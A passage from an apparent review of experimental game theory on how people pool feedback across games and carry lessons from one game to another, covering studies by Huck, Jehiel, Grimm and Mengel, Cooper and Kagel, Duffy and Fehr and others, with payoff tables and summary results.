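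Schmidt and colleagues related cooperation to three features of the payoffs. *Greed* is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, *fear* is what she loses by cooperating with a defector, and *cooperators' gain* is how much more mutual cooperation pays than mutual defection. In the first prisoner's dilemma above, with payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0, these are 5, 4 and 3 points before any rescaling. Cooperation rates varied with all three and with how the experimenters matched the players.

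### Why players track some differences and ignore others

The two designs' results seem to disagree because the designs measure different things. The jumps in cooperation in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment show that players responded to the payoffs of the present game. A player who kept one running total for all six dilemmas and only repeated what had paid off so far would cooperate about as often in one round as in the next. Cooper and Van Huyck's players also responded to the present game, since the present k affected their choices about six times as much as the previous k, but they did not discount feedback from unlike games. Nobody has reported the same test for the six dilemmas, so players there may have pooled feedback across games just as much.

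The incentives also differ. In a stag hunt, a player who is sure that her partner will hunt stag has no reason to look at x, because stag is the best reply at every value below 1. Once a group reaches that convention, its members are right to ignore the payoffs. A prisoner's dilemma has no such convention. When partners change every round, those who cooperate must have some reason other than money, such as a sense of fairness. In the same example, cooperating with a cooperator costs 5 points, but it would cost only 1 if the lone defector earned 8 instead of 12. As long as some people weigh this cost against their reasons for cooperating, cooperation should vary with the payoffs.

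The changes are also easier to see in the dilemmas, where the numbers in the table change. In the k-th-lowest game, the table is the same in every round and the only change is the announced k, which determines whose choice the columns refer to. A player can easily carry over last round's m without considering whether it still means the same thing.

The number of rounds may explain part of the contrast. Rankin and colleagues' players also distinguished between low and high values of x in their first rounds and stopped only later in a series of 75, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' players had 24 rounds. Cooperation usually declines when people repeat a single prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, and if it fell close to zero in all six games, the jumps would disappear too. But players could learn to defect in all six without treating the games as similar, because defection pays more in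 each game.

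## Experiments that vary the feedback players get across games

Cooper and Van Huyck's players seem to have pooled feedback from very different games, although they could look up earlier rounds with the same k in an on-screen history table. They may have found the table too much trouble to use, but this is unconfirmed because every player had it. Jehiel's interpretations of analogy classes suggest that people may pool feedback in this way because they see only averages or because they simplify a full record to make learning easier.

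People may pool feedback from different games because the records they see don't separate the games, or because pooling is easier. Experimenters can tell these reasons apart by keeping the games fixed and changing what players see of past play. For example, if coarse records are the only reason bidders pool, an auction house could end their mistakes by publishing finer ones, but if bidders pool because it is easier, finer records will help only if they can be read without much effort.

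### Three predictions for one pair of games

Jehiel uses pairs of games like the ones below, in which game 2 is game 1 with the two action names swapped. The numbers are illustrative and show a player's own payoff. Both players face the same payoffs, and the two games are equally common. Players meet a new partner each round and know which game they are in.

| Player's choice | Game 1, partner plays a | Game 1, partner plays b | Game 2, partner plays a | Game 2, partner plays b |
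|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **b** | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In game 1, the best reply to *a* is *b*, and the best reply to *b* is *a*. A group that learns about each game separately settles on playing *a* two thirds of the time in game 1 and one third of the time in game 2, where the two actions earn the same. This is the Nash equilibrium in which all members of the group behave alike.

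Now suppose players see only the share of a choices across both games combined, and this share is one half. In game 1 they expect 4 from a and 3.5 from b, so they all choose a. In game 2 they all choose b. The combined share of a is therefore still one half, so the feedback does not contradict their expectations. In this analogy-based expectation equilibrium, each player's expectations are right on average but wrong for each game. Everyone earns 5, more than the 4.33 of the Nash equilibrium, though any one player could earn 6 by switching.

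The players in Mengel's model instead pool their own actions. They choose one action for both games, and end up choosing action a 50 per cent of the time in each. The predicted share of a in game 1 is therefore 67 per cent with no pooling, 100 per cent if players pool their beliefs about others, and 50 per cent if they pool their own actions. Differences this large would be easy to detect in a laboratory.

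Players who see a pooled summary need not reach the second outcome. A player who chooses a in game 1 and b in game 2 might guess that others, who face the same payoffs, do the same. She might also notice that she always earns 5 from a in game 1, which can happen only if her partners play a. Jehiel assumes that players rely more on published statistics than on their own results, and that they expect the same behaviour in both games. This expectation requires only one number per analogy class, and players can check it against the statistics without calculating anything. An experiment with pooled summaries also tests these assumptions.

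### The same record in an easy and a hard form

In *Feedback spillover and analogy-based expectations*, Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011) had subjects play one of two games in each round. Some subjects saw only the overall distribution of their opponents' choices across both games. Others saw how often each action had occurred in each game, in forms that varied in how easy they were to use.

When subjects saw only the pooled distribution, their play settled down to an analogy-based expectation equilibrium. When they had the full record, whether Nash equilibrium or analogy-based expectation equilibrium better described long-run play depended on how the same information was presented. *Learning spillover and analogy-based expectations*, a 2007 working-paper version, attributes this to players forming a more immediate impression of the overall distribution when they can't easily access the feedback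 for each game.

The pair of games above shows how this might happen. Suppose a player learns that 100 past choices were split as 40 a and 10 b in game 1, and 10 a and 40 b in game 2. To predict her partner's choice in game 1, she must use only the game 1 choices, which give an 80 per cent chance of a and make b the better choice. If she instead counts a across both games, she gets 50 per cent and chooses a. She then behaves as though she had seen only the totals, even though she has all the information she needs.

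This result fits poorly with any theory in which the games alone determine how similar they are. The games were the same whether the record was easy or hard to read, so a similarity function based on payoffs or on the number of equilibria would assign them the same similarity in both cases. Yet the form of the record changed how much experience of one game affected play in the other. The result also fits poorly with the usual defence of equilibrium, that people correct their mistakes as evidence accumulates. Subjects with the less accessible record had the evidence, but their final play was still consistent with pooling.

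An equilibrium that describes play better than another may still fit some players poorly. If half the people in a group pool and half don't, the comparison could favor either equilibrium.

### More games and better summaries

Pooling should also depend on how many games a player has to keep track of. Grimm and Mengel (2012), in *An experiment on learning in a multiple games environment*, had people play 100 rounds and drew each round's game at random from a set of either two or six. Each game therefore came up about 50 times in the two-game set and about 17 times in the six-game set, scattered among rounds of the five others. The experiment also varied how much summary information players received.

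Play generally converged to the unique Nash equilibrium when there were only two games or when players received extensive summaries, but not when there were six games and no extensive summaries. This suggests that players' main difficulty with six games was keeping track of what had happened, and that most could tell the games apart when given good summaries.

Players who failed to reach equilibrium still chose systematically. In the working-paper version of *An Experiment on Learning in a Multiple Games Environment*, play in the difficult condition settled on a stable distribution of actions, and every choice could be explained by pooled beliefs or pooled actions. Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, read the data as compatible with either kind of pooling. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that people pool than that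 they pool beliefs or actions in particular.

Two other findings fit the idea that people group games together because separating them takes effort. When Grimm and Mengel fitted learning models to the choices, finer categories best explained the Nash choices and coarser categories best explained the rest. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, also chose Nash actions more often, though a correlation with test scores can't show that effort was the cause.

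Players also learned to play strategically equivalent games in the same way. Games are strategically equivalent if they differ only in ways that leave everyone's best replies unchanged, such as adding the same amount to every payoff. Treating such games alike is sensible, so some of the influence between games was not a mistake.

### When adapting leads to the wrong lesson

*Adaptive Social Learning* (March, 2016) works out in theory how different kinds of feedback should affect learning when people choose in turn and see the choices made before theirs. In the simplest version, Anna and Bob each decide whether to make an investment that costs 1/2 and pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each has a private hint about which it will be. Anna goes first and follows hers. Bob sees her decision but doesn't know how reliable her hints are.

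Bob can find out by counting how often Anna invests when the investment turns out well and when it turns out badly. If he learns the result after every round and keeps separate counts for separate settings, his estimate becomes accurate, and he ends up behaving like a fully informed, rational player. March shows that both conditions matter.

Suppose there are two equally common settings. Anna's hints are right 60 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other, while Bob's are right 70 and 95 per cent. Bob's hints are better in both, so he should always follow them. But if he keeps a single count of how often Anna is right across both settings, he concludes that she is right 75 per cent of the time. Because 75 is higher than 70, he gives way to her whenever they disagree in the first setting, and is right 60 per cent of the time there instead of 70. More experience doesn't help,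 because his count converges on 75 per cent.

Bob would do better if he gave his own hint more weight than Bayes's rule does. Under that rule, he weighs his own odds of 7 to 3 against Anna's apparent odds of 3 to 1. If he raised his own odds to the power 1.3, he would narrowly favour his hint and choose correctly in both settings. With other numbers, he would gain from trusting himself less. If his hints were right 55 per cent of the time in the first setting and 80 per cent in the second, he would wrongly stick to them in the second, where Anna is right 90 per cent of the time. March concludes that people who pool should differ in how much weight they give their own information.

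In March's simulations, Bob does better with a single pooled count than with two separate ones, as long as the number of rounds is not too large. This is another example of the bias-variance trade-off.

The other condition fails if Bob learns how an investment turned out only when he invests. Suppose Anna invests, Bob follows, and the investment pays off. The next time, Anna rejects, and Bob invests anyway and loses. In his records, Anna has invested every time the investment was good and rejected every time it was bad. From then on he rejects whenever she does, so he never sees a result that could show she was wrong to reject. He can end up imitating her this way even if her hints are hardly better than coin tosses. Steiner and Stewart's pessimistic investor gets stuck in a similar way, but Bob's error is about how much someone else knows.

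March suggests that the same mechanism helps explain why some parents refuse vaccines because of anecdotes. This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it. In the model, the trap provably exists and people fall into it with some positive probability, but it would take an experiment to show how often they do.

### Two games at the same time

In the experiments above, players played one game at a time. Bednar and colleagues had 164 students at the University of Michigan play two different games in every round, side by side on the screen, each with a different partner. Another 48 students played only one game. Partners stayed the same for at least 200 rounds, and after that each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another.

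Players chose between a selfish action, S, and an alternative, C. The table shows a player's own payoffs.

| Game | Both play C | C against S | S against C | Both play S | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 2 | 10 | 4 | Both play C |
| Strong alternation | 7 | 4 | 14 | 5 | Take turns at S |
| Weak alternation | 7 | 4 | 11 | 5 | Take turns at S |
| Self-interest | 7 | 2 | 9 | 10 | Both play S |

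Taking turns earns each player an average of 9 in strong alternation and 7.5 in weak alternation, against 7 from steady cooperation.

People did worse when they played two games. Across the first three games in the table, pairs reached the best joint outcome 54 per cent of the time when they played one game and 36 per cent when they played two. In the strong alternation game, the share fell from 71 to 45 per cent. Only the self-interest game was almost unaffected, at over 99 per cent.

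A second game might simply divide people's attention, which Bednar and colleagues call *cognitive load*. In that case, the difficulty of the other game should matter, but not the way of playing it encourages. In the prisoner's dilemma results, the way of playing did seem to matter. Efficiency here is how far players got from the lowest possible joint payoff toward the highest.

| Prisoner's dilemma played | Both play S | Taking turns | Efficiency |
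|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 15% | 73% |
| With strong alternation | 23% | 21% | 64% |
| With weak alternation | 39% | 9% | 54% |
| With self-interest | 46% | 5% | 52% |

Players did worst in the prisoner's dilemma when the other game was self-interest. They were twice as likely to end up both choosing S as when the other game was strong alternation. Yet self-interest was the easiest of the four games, taking players only 0.62 seconds per round, so it should have left them the most attention for the dilemma. The other game also made a difference in weak alternation, where pairs cooperated 31 per cent of the time when the other game was a prisoner's dilemma and 11 per cent when it was strong alternation.

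Each of these pairings had only six independent groups, and the contrast between self-interest and strong alternation in the dilemma has a p-value of 0.10. The difference in cooperation in weak alternation has stronger support (p = 0.022). Cognitive load may also matter, since weak alternation was most efficient when players played it alongside the easy game.

Bednar and colleagues propose that games with steady outcomes influence play in games with variable ones. They measure variation by *entropy*, which is 0 if a game always produces the same one of its four outcomes and 2 if all four are equally common. The self-interest game scored 0.02, the prisoner's dilemma and the strong alternation game 1.68 each, and the weak alternation game 1.98. The measure is crude because it ignores the order of outcomes. A pair that takes turns perfectly scores 1, even though its next move is predictable.

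### Why this kind of influence need not be learning

A player learns from a similar event when what happened in one game changes what she expects or does in another. When two games run together, play in one can also depend on the other for reasons besides learning. A player may decide in round 1, before she has seen any results, to use one rule for both games because it saves effort, or she may neglect the harder game.

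The other game can also affect a player's choices in the dilemma through her partner. Everyone in a group played the same two games, each with two different neighbours. If her partner in the dilemma turns selfish because of the other game, she may turn selfish in response. She has then learned in the ordinary way, from this partner in this game, and may have carried nothing over from the other game herself.

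An effect that grows with experience is more likely to come from learning. Bednar and colleagues found such an effect in the strong alternation game, where pairs cooperated 15 per cent of the time if the other game was a prisoner's dilemma and 7 per cent if it was self-interest. The gap was wider in the second hundred rounds, at 13 and 1 per cent. But the effect of a common rule that people adopt at the start could also grow, because partners need time to settle into it.

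A better test compares games played at the same time with the same games played in sequence. *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games*, by Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta, does this with a minimum game and a median game. In the median game, payoffs depend on the group's middle choice, so a few low choices do little harm. According to Bednar and colleagues, cooperation carried over from the median game to a later minimum game, but not when people played both at once.

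Bednar and colleagues count this in favour of their account because the steadier game influenced the more variable one. However, their account concerns games played at the same time, and in that condition there was no influence. One plausible reason is that a group needs to establish a convention in one game before it can carry it to another. If the games run at the same time, play in the minimum game may collapse before players have learned much from the median game.

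In another experiment with simultaneous games, Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter had people play two identical games with different opponents, and found that play in one did not affect the other. If players had pooled what they saw across both groups, one group's behaviour would have shaped what they expected from the other. They apparently judged each group by its own record, which should be easy when there are only two.

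### Coarse feedback as a cause

Huck and colleagues provide the clearest causal evidence because they changed the feedback while keeping the games the same. Coarse feedback was enough to produce learning by analogy, but it was not necessary, since a complete record in an inconvenient form could have the same effect. Grimm and Mengel's extensive summaries had the opposite effect, helping players keep even six games apart. This evidence suggests that people pool games largely because it is easier than separating them, with coarse feedback as the extreme case in which separating them is impossible.

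Outside the laboratory, this makes the cause hard to identify from choices alone. A bidder who never received a breakdown of past bids will bid the same way as one who received it but never worked through it. To know whether better records would change their behaviour, a researcher has to find out what each bidder saw and how hard that information was to use.

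## Experiments on carrying a lesson to a different game

In the experiments on feedback, people played several games at once or in random order. Other experimenters had people finish one game before starting the next, and compared them with a control group that played only the second game.

### From a guessing game to a payoff table

Mengel and Sciubba used this design with 206 students at Maastricht University. Fixed groups of four first played a guessing game five times. Each player named a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number was closest to a target won €5.

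For some groups, the target was 70 per cent of the group's average guess. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 70, and nobody gains by guessing higher. If everyone realises this, the target can't exceed 49, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 34 and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. Game theorists call this reasoning *iterated elimination of dominated strategies*. For other groups, the target was the average itself. Any number is then an equilibrium if everyone guesses it, so players have to predict which number the others will find natural. By the fifth round, the average guess was about 9 in the 70 per cent groups and about 40 in the others.

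The second game had three actions (High, Medium and Low), and players met a new partner in each of ten rounds. Players could solve one version by elimination. The table shows a player's own payoffs.

| Player's choice | Partner plays High | Partner plays Medium | Partner plays Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| **Medium** | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| **Low** | 8 | 6 | 10 |

High pays more than Low whatever the partner does, so neither player should choose Low. Once Low is ruled out, Medium pays more than High against both remaining actions, so both players should choose Medium. The other two versions were coordination games, in which any matching pair of actions is an equilibrium. In one, every match paid 10. In the other, matching on High, Medium or Low paid 10, 12 or 15 respectively.

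The 70 per cent game thus resembles the solvable game in its logic, and the 100 per cent game resembles the coordination games, but the payoffs, the number of players and the look of the game differ. In the solvable game, the share of players who chose Medium changed as follows.

| First game | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 96% |
| Guessing, target 70% of average | 41% | 96% |
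| Guessing, target 100% of average | 54% | 66% |

Players from the 70 per cent game started no better than newcomers, but they learned faster and overtook them at about the fifth round. Over all ten rounds they chose Medium 75 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for newcomers. Players from the 100 per cent game barely learned. The harm from playing the wrong game first is therefore clearer than the benefit from playing the right one.

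### Why habits and beliefs about people can't explain it

A player who only repeats what has paid off, and who carries it over by strategy name, would have produced the opposite pattern. Low guesses won in the 70 per cent game, so that game would have made her more likely to choose Low, which she should never choose. Middling guesses won in the 100 per cent game, so that game would have made her more likely to choose Medium, the equilibrium. If she ignored the names, she would have had nothing to carry over, and all three groups would have learned at the same speed.

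Players did carry over the action names a little. In the first five rounds, those who had played the 70 per cent game chose Low more often than newcomers did, though still rarely.

Learning about the other people doesn't explain the results either. Five rounds of watching others guess should help a player predict them, or at worst have no effect, so neither guessing game should slow her down. Mengel and Sciubba therefore conclude that players also learned something about the structure of the game.

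A weakness of this argument is that experience with other people can mislead. Someone who has watched a group settle on middling numbers may conclude that its members choose by hunch. If she expects her partners in the solvable game to choose at random, her best choice is High, which earns 11.3 on average, compared with 9.3 for Medium. But ten rounds of results should have corrected this belief, as they did for newcomers.

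Mengel and Sciubba suggest that a game of intuition puts people in the wrong mode of thinking for a game of reasoning, and they cite evidence that the two kinds of game engage different parts of the brain. This would explain the slow learning even if no lesson carried over. It doesn't explain why the 70 per cent game made learning faster, unless that game put people in the right mode. With only about 23 people in each condition, the experiment can't show whether people carried over a mode of thinking or a principle.

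### Coordination games and borrowed names

Names had more effect in the coordination games, where players can use any shared association to settle on the same action. In the version where every match paid 10, newcomers chose High 98 per cent of the time without such help, probably because it never paid less than 8. After the 100 per cent guessing game, a quarter of players opened with Medium, compared with 4 per cent of newcomers. After the 70 per cent game, 13 per cent opened with Low, compared with no newcomers.

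Both groups matched their partners less often than newcomers did. Players from the 100 per cent game recovered and eventually matched more than 90 per cent of the time, while those from the 70 per cent game hardly improved.

When matching on Low paid most, choosing an action by its name in the earlier game could help. In this case, 88 per cent of players from the 70 per cent game opened with Low, against 62 per cent of newcomers. Players from the 100 per cent game began badly, with 29 per cent choosing Medium, but then learned faster than the other two groups.

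In the published version, *Extrapolation and structural similarity in games*, Mengel and Sciubba (2014) conclude that existing theories of learning in games can't explain such effects. The coordination results show that strategic similarity alone can't explain them either, since a similar first game made play worse at the start.

### An ordinary start and faster learning

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) found the same pattern between games that were much more alike. In *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"*, people played one guessing game and then another with a different target. Their first guesses in the second game were no better than newcomers' guesses, but they then moved towards the equilibrium faster. They may have learned how a group's guesses change from round to round, which helps only once the guesses have started to change.

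Whether this counts as transfer depends on the measure. Cooper and Kagel cite it as a case of no transfer, which is fair if transfer means seeing at once how to play the new game, since Mengel and Sciubba found none of that in the solvable game.

In *Between-game rule learning in dissimilar symmetric normal-form games* (2012), Haruvy and Stahl tested whether learning transfers between games whose actions don't correspond. People played ten such games for three rounds each and carried over rules of reasoning from one game to the next. As the series went on, they relied less on rules that ignore what the partner will do and more on rules that predict the partner's choice and respond to it. Their predictions became only slightly more sophisticated.

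### Signalling games and the effect of words

David Cooper spent much of a decade studying transfer with John Kagel, using a game between a monopolist and a possible rival. The monopolist is equally likely to have high or low costs and chooses an output from 1 to 7. The rival sees the output but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. Entering pays only against a high-cost monopolist.

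Monopolists who ignore the rival produce 2 if their costs are high and 4 if their costs are low, so the rival can infer their costs from their output. In the first version of the game, a rival who can't tell the two types apart expects to earn 187 by entering and 250 by staying out. High-cost monopolists therefore gradually learn to produce 4 as well, and rivals stay out. Economists call this a *pooling equilibrium*.

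The second version changes only the rival's payoffs, so that entering is worth 350 on average and staying out 250. A high-cost monopolist can no longer keep rivals out by producing the same output as low-cost ones. Low-cost monopolists now have to set themselves apart by producing 6 or 7, which a high-cost monopolist can't profitably copy. As in the first version, the monopolist must consider what the rival will conclude from her output. A player who has learned only the habit of producing 4 will keep doing so, even though it is no longer the right choice.

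In an early experiment, reported in Cooper and Kagel's *Learning and transfer in signaling games*, players who switched to a second version of the game played more strategically than newcomers to that version. Fictitious play did not predict this, because a player who relies on past play would expect rivals to stay out again when she produces 4. The model fit the data once Cooper and Kagel added a growing share of players who foresee how rivals' new payoffs will affect their choices. In *Lessons Learned*, Cooper and Kagel (2003) call the amount of transfer surprising, since psychologists had mostly found that people fail to apply what they learn in one setting to another.

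Whether individuals transferred the lesson depended on the wording of the instructions. Cooper and Kagel (2007) compared two wordings of the same games in *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning*. The abstract wording, standard in economics experiments, referred to "A players" of types A1 and A2, who chose numbers, and "B players", who answered X or Y. The meaningful wording referred to existing firms with high or low costs, to output, and to another firm that could enter the industry. Everyone had played the pooling version in a separate session, usually about a week earlier.

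Just before the switch, more than 90 per cent of low-cost monopolists produced 4 under both wordings. In the first eight games after the switch, 88 per cent of those with abstract wording still produced 4, and only 7 per cent produced more. Newcomers played strategically more often, so the transfer was negative. With meaningful wording, 35 per cent produced 5 or 6, almost three times the newcomers' share. The gap between the two wordings remained large for the next eight games and was no longer statistically significant in the eight after that.

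The size of the early benefit is uncertain, because monopolists also respond to what rivals do. When Cooper and Kagel controlled for how often rivals entered, the advantage over newcomers in the first eight games halved and was no longer significant, though the advantage in later games remained. The negative transfer under abstract wording also persisted. *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2001) had found that meaningful wording helps newcomers too, but that can't explain the transfer, because the newcomers here read the same wording.

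Cooper and Kagel relate the result to a card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must pick the two they need to turn over to check that every card with an A has a 4 on its other side. About 10 per cent of people find the answer, which is A and 7. When Wason replaced the letters and numbers with a sensible everyday rule, most people chose correctly. On this account, people reason with a simplified picture of the situation instead of formal logic, and they can picture someone with motives when they read "another firm that may enter" but not when they read "X or Y".

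Meaningful wording can also make it harder to carry a lesson to a different game. In a second experiment, Cooper and Kagel kept the strategic structure of the game but rescaled the payoffs and turned the table upside down. Players kept improving under abstract wording, but under meaningful wording, where the monopolists' choice also changed from an output to a price, strategic play stalled at 39 per cent for eight games before almost catching up. The effect was small and isn't statistically significant after allowing for differences between sessions, although an earlier experiment at another university produced a similar stall.

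### Two heads

A team of two should solve a problem at least as soon as its better member would alone. If a share p of individuals have solved it by a certain round, then 1 − (1 − p)² of teams should have too, or 64 per cent when p is 40 per cent. Psychologists call this the "truth wins" standard, and groups in their experiments usually fall short of it.

Cooper and Kagel's teams, who discussed each choice by instant message, matched the standard in their first block of games and beat it afterwards. Among low-cost teams, 94 per cent played strategically before the change from output to price and 99 per cent did afterwards, with no stall. Their messages show why, as half of the 34 teams remarked on the changes to the table, most of the rest went straight to the right choice, and only two had any trouble.

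Teams also transferred the lesson under abstract wording in Cooper and Kagel's 2005 experiment. When they switched from the pooling version to the second version, they showed strong positive transfer, whereas individuals in the same situation did worse than newcomers. Judging by their messages, the teams succeeded because they looked at the game from the rival's side and so realised that the new payoffs would bring more entry at the old output. Discussion and meaningful words may therefore both help by making players think about what the rival wants.

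People may not carry a lesson from one auction to another when nothing prompts them to. In a *common-value auction*, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only an estimate of its value. The winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated most, and so pays too much. Cooper and Kagel recount that people who had learned to avoid this mistake against a few rivals made it again against many. Experience with sealed bids helped in auctions where the price rises openly, but the reverse wasn't true.

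### Precedents and habits

A group that has reached a good equilibrium may also carry its success into the next game, even if the reasoning in the two games is different. Knez and Camerer (2000) found that groups that had coordinated efficiently in a minimum game cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma, with seven actions in both games. Devetag's *Precedent transfer in coordination games* (2005) began with a *critical-mass game*, in which an action pays well only if enough people take it. Most groups that played it efficiently went on to reach the best equilibrium of a minimum game with seven actions. Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta found similar effects in groups that moved from a median game to a minimum game, as did Cooper and Van Huyck in groups that moved from stag hunts to the k-th-lowest game.

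In *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016), people first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with rules that favoured either cooperation or defection. They then played several other games once each with strangers, including a public goods game, a trust game and a *dictator game*, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. People from the cooperative setting were more generous in the later games. The effect was strongest among those who tend to rely on quick rules of thumb.

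A belief about other people could explain more generous play in the trust game, where a player's earnings depend on what the other player does, but not in the dictator game, where they don't. A habit or a sense of what is normal in the experiment could explain both.

### A precedent that did not carry over

In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) set up a seemingly easy test of precedent, using two games that have the same actions and differ in only one payoff number.

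| Player's choice | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 20 | 0 |
| **Y** | T | 10 |

The game is a stag hunt when T is 10 or 15 and a prisoner's dilemma when T is 25 or 30. Duffy and Fehr measured similarity by the difference between the two values of T that a group faced, so 15 and 25 are more similar than 10 and 30.

The experiment involved 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh, divided into 14 groups of ten. In each round, players faced a random, anonymous member of their group. After each round, somebody rolled a die, and a six ended the sequence. Each group played several sequences of one game, about 30 rounds in all, then about 30 rounds of the other game, and then returned to the first.

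Both games have an equilibrium in which everyone always chooses X. In the prisoner's dilemma, strangers need a threat to sustain cooperation. In 1992, the economist Michihiro Kandori described one in which everyone cooperates until they meet a defector and then defects for good. A single defection would spread through the group, and this threat can keep everyone cooperating. A group that learned to play X in the stag hunt could therefore continue to do so in the dilemma. The table shows how often players chose X.

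| Order of games | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (10), dilemma (30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Stag hunt (15), dilemma (25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Groups' choices depended almost entirely on the game they were currently playing. Groups that had defected on one another for 30 rounds played the stag hunt almost exactly like newcomers. Groups with perfect records in the stag hunt cooperated no more in the dilemma than groups without such a record. If anything, they were less trusting. In the first round of the dilemma, 40 per cent of players from the stag hunt with T at 10 chose X, against 60 per cent of those who started with the dilemma, though chance could explain the difference.

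Players' expectations changed too. Before the first round of most sequences, Duffy and Fehr asked players how many of the other nine people would choose X. Those who moved from the stag hunt with T at 10 to the dilemma expected 88 per cent to choose X at the start of the session, but only 49 per cent at the start of the dilemma. They predicted how the same people would respond to the new payoffs, rather than treating the stag hunt as evidence of how trusting those people were in general.

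Experience in the previous game had little effect on a player's first choice after the game changed. The player's first choice of the session mattered more, as those who had opened with X were about 15 to 28 percentage points more likely to choose X after a later change. This looks like a lasting difference between people rather than something they learned.

Duffy and Fehr found apparent transfer in two of the 14 groups. Both played the more similar pair of games, and in both the poor equilibrium persisted. The first group defected throughout the dilemma and then chose X only 9 per cent of the time in the stag hunt. The second group, one of four that began with the same stag hunt, also came to play Y there without any earlier game, which makes the first group's result less striking. The second group then chose Y in the dilemma, as every other group did. Duffy and Fehr point out that it began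 the dilemma with unusually little cooperation, but this is weak evidence for a link between similarity and transfer. No group carried efficient play from the stag hunt into the dilemma.

Duffy and Fehr suggest that their design may have prompted people to change their behaviour. The instructions presented both payoff tables, and the screen showed one in red and the other in black, so players may have felt that the experimenter expected them to respond to the change. Duffy and Fehr doubt that this fully explains the results. People played each game in the second stage as others had played it in the first, before any change had happened. Behaviour also changed less when the games were more similar, and people's stated expectations changed along with their choices.

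The first of these replies is weaker than it seems, because players in the first stage had also read about both tables and could already see the contrast. The payoffs are a simpler explanation. In the stag hunt, players can keep playing X together without the threat of punishment, but in the dilemma each player immediately gains 5 or 10 points by defecting against a cooperator. Everyone must then trust all nine others not to defect, and their good record in a game without that temptation is poor evidence that they will cooperate in the dilemma.

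### Which conditions go with transfer

| Study | First game | Second game | What the games shared | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengel and Sciubba | Guessing, 70% target | Solvable by elimination | Logic | Positive: 75% equilibrium play, against 70% for newcomers |
| Mengel and Sciubba | Guessing, 100% target | Solvable by elimination | Names of actions | Negative: 66% equilibrium play at the end, against 96% |
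| Ho, Camerer and Weigelt | Guessing | Guessing, new target | Logic and format | None at first, then faster learning |
| Haruvy and Stahl | Several payoff tables | Further payoff tables | Need to predict the partner | Positive: more players predicted the partner's choice |
| Cooper and Kagel, abstract wording | Signalling, pooling | Signalling, no pooling | Logic, actions | Negative: 7% strategic play, below newcomers |
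| Cooper and Kagel, meaningful wording | Signalling, pooling | Signalling, no pooling | Logic, actions, familiar setting | Positive: 35%, almost three times newcomers |
| Knez and Camerer | Minimum game | Prisoner's dilemma | Seven actions, good joint outcome | Positive: more cooperation |
| Devetag | Critical-mass game | Minimum game | Good joint outcome | Positive in most groups |
| Peysakhovich and Rand | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Games played once | A norm of cooperation or defection | Later play followed the norm |
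| Cooper and Van Huyck | 75 stag hunts | k-th-lowest game | People, good joint outcome | Positive: higher choices, most of all at low k |
| Duffy and Fehr | Stag hunt or dilemma | The other one | People, actions, all payoffs but one | None in 12 of 14 groups |

Closeness of payoffs predicts transfer poorly. Subjects transferred almost nothing between Duffy and Fehr's games, which differ in one number, but they transferred some of what they learned between Mengel and Sciubba's games, which differ in nearly everything. A similarity function based on distances between payoffs would predict more transfer between Duffy and Fehr's games.

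Knez and Camerer's result is harder to reconcile with Duffy and Fehr's, since both studies tested whether efficient coordination leads to cooperation. One likely reason for the conflict is how well players could use rewards and punishments to sustain cooperation in the second game. Duffy and Fehr's players met a random stranger from a group of ten in every round, so they couldn't reward or punish anyone in particular. In Chang's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where partners stayed together for a whole match, cooperation did carry over from an easy game to a hard one.

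Negative transfer occurred when an old action or way of thinking still looked suitable but no longer was. An obvious break between the games doesn't always prevent this. Cooper and Kagel handed out new payoff tables and announced the change, yet 88 per cent of low-cost monopolists given abstract wording kept their old output. Duffy and Fehr's players adjusted within a round. Their games changed a number in each player's own payoffs, but Cooper and Kagel changed only the rival's payoffs. The monopolists therefore had to work out how the change affected the rival before they could see that it mattered to them. Meaningful wording and having a partner to talk to both helped them work this out.

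## What players treat as similar, judged from their choices

If close payoffs are a poor guide to transfer, researchers need another way to tell which games players see as similar. People can't always describe the similarities they act on, so most of the evidence comes from their choices. Some experimenters compare how people play many games. Others give people a set of past cases and check whether they use it as case-based theory predicts. Others fit similarity-weighted models to data from earlier experiments.

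### A map of 78 games

In *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026) studied every game in which two players have two actions each and each player's four possible payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. These games include the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. There are 576 such payoff tables, but many differ only in the names of the actions or players, which leaves 78 distinct games. Both players face the same problem in 12 of these games and different problems in the other 66, so there are 144 distinct roles.

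The experimenters recruited 450 people in the United Kingdom online, and each person chose in all 144 roles. The median choice took 4.5 seconds. Between rounds, participants did not learn what others had done, so the choices show how people respond to a game when they first see it.

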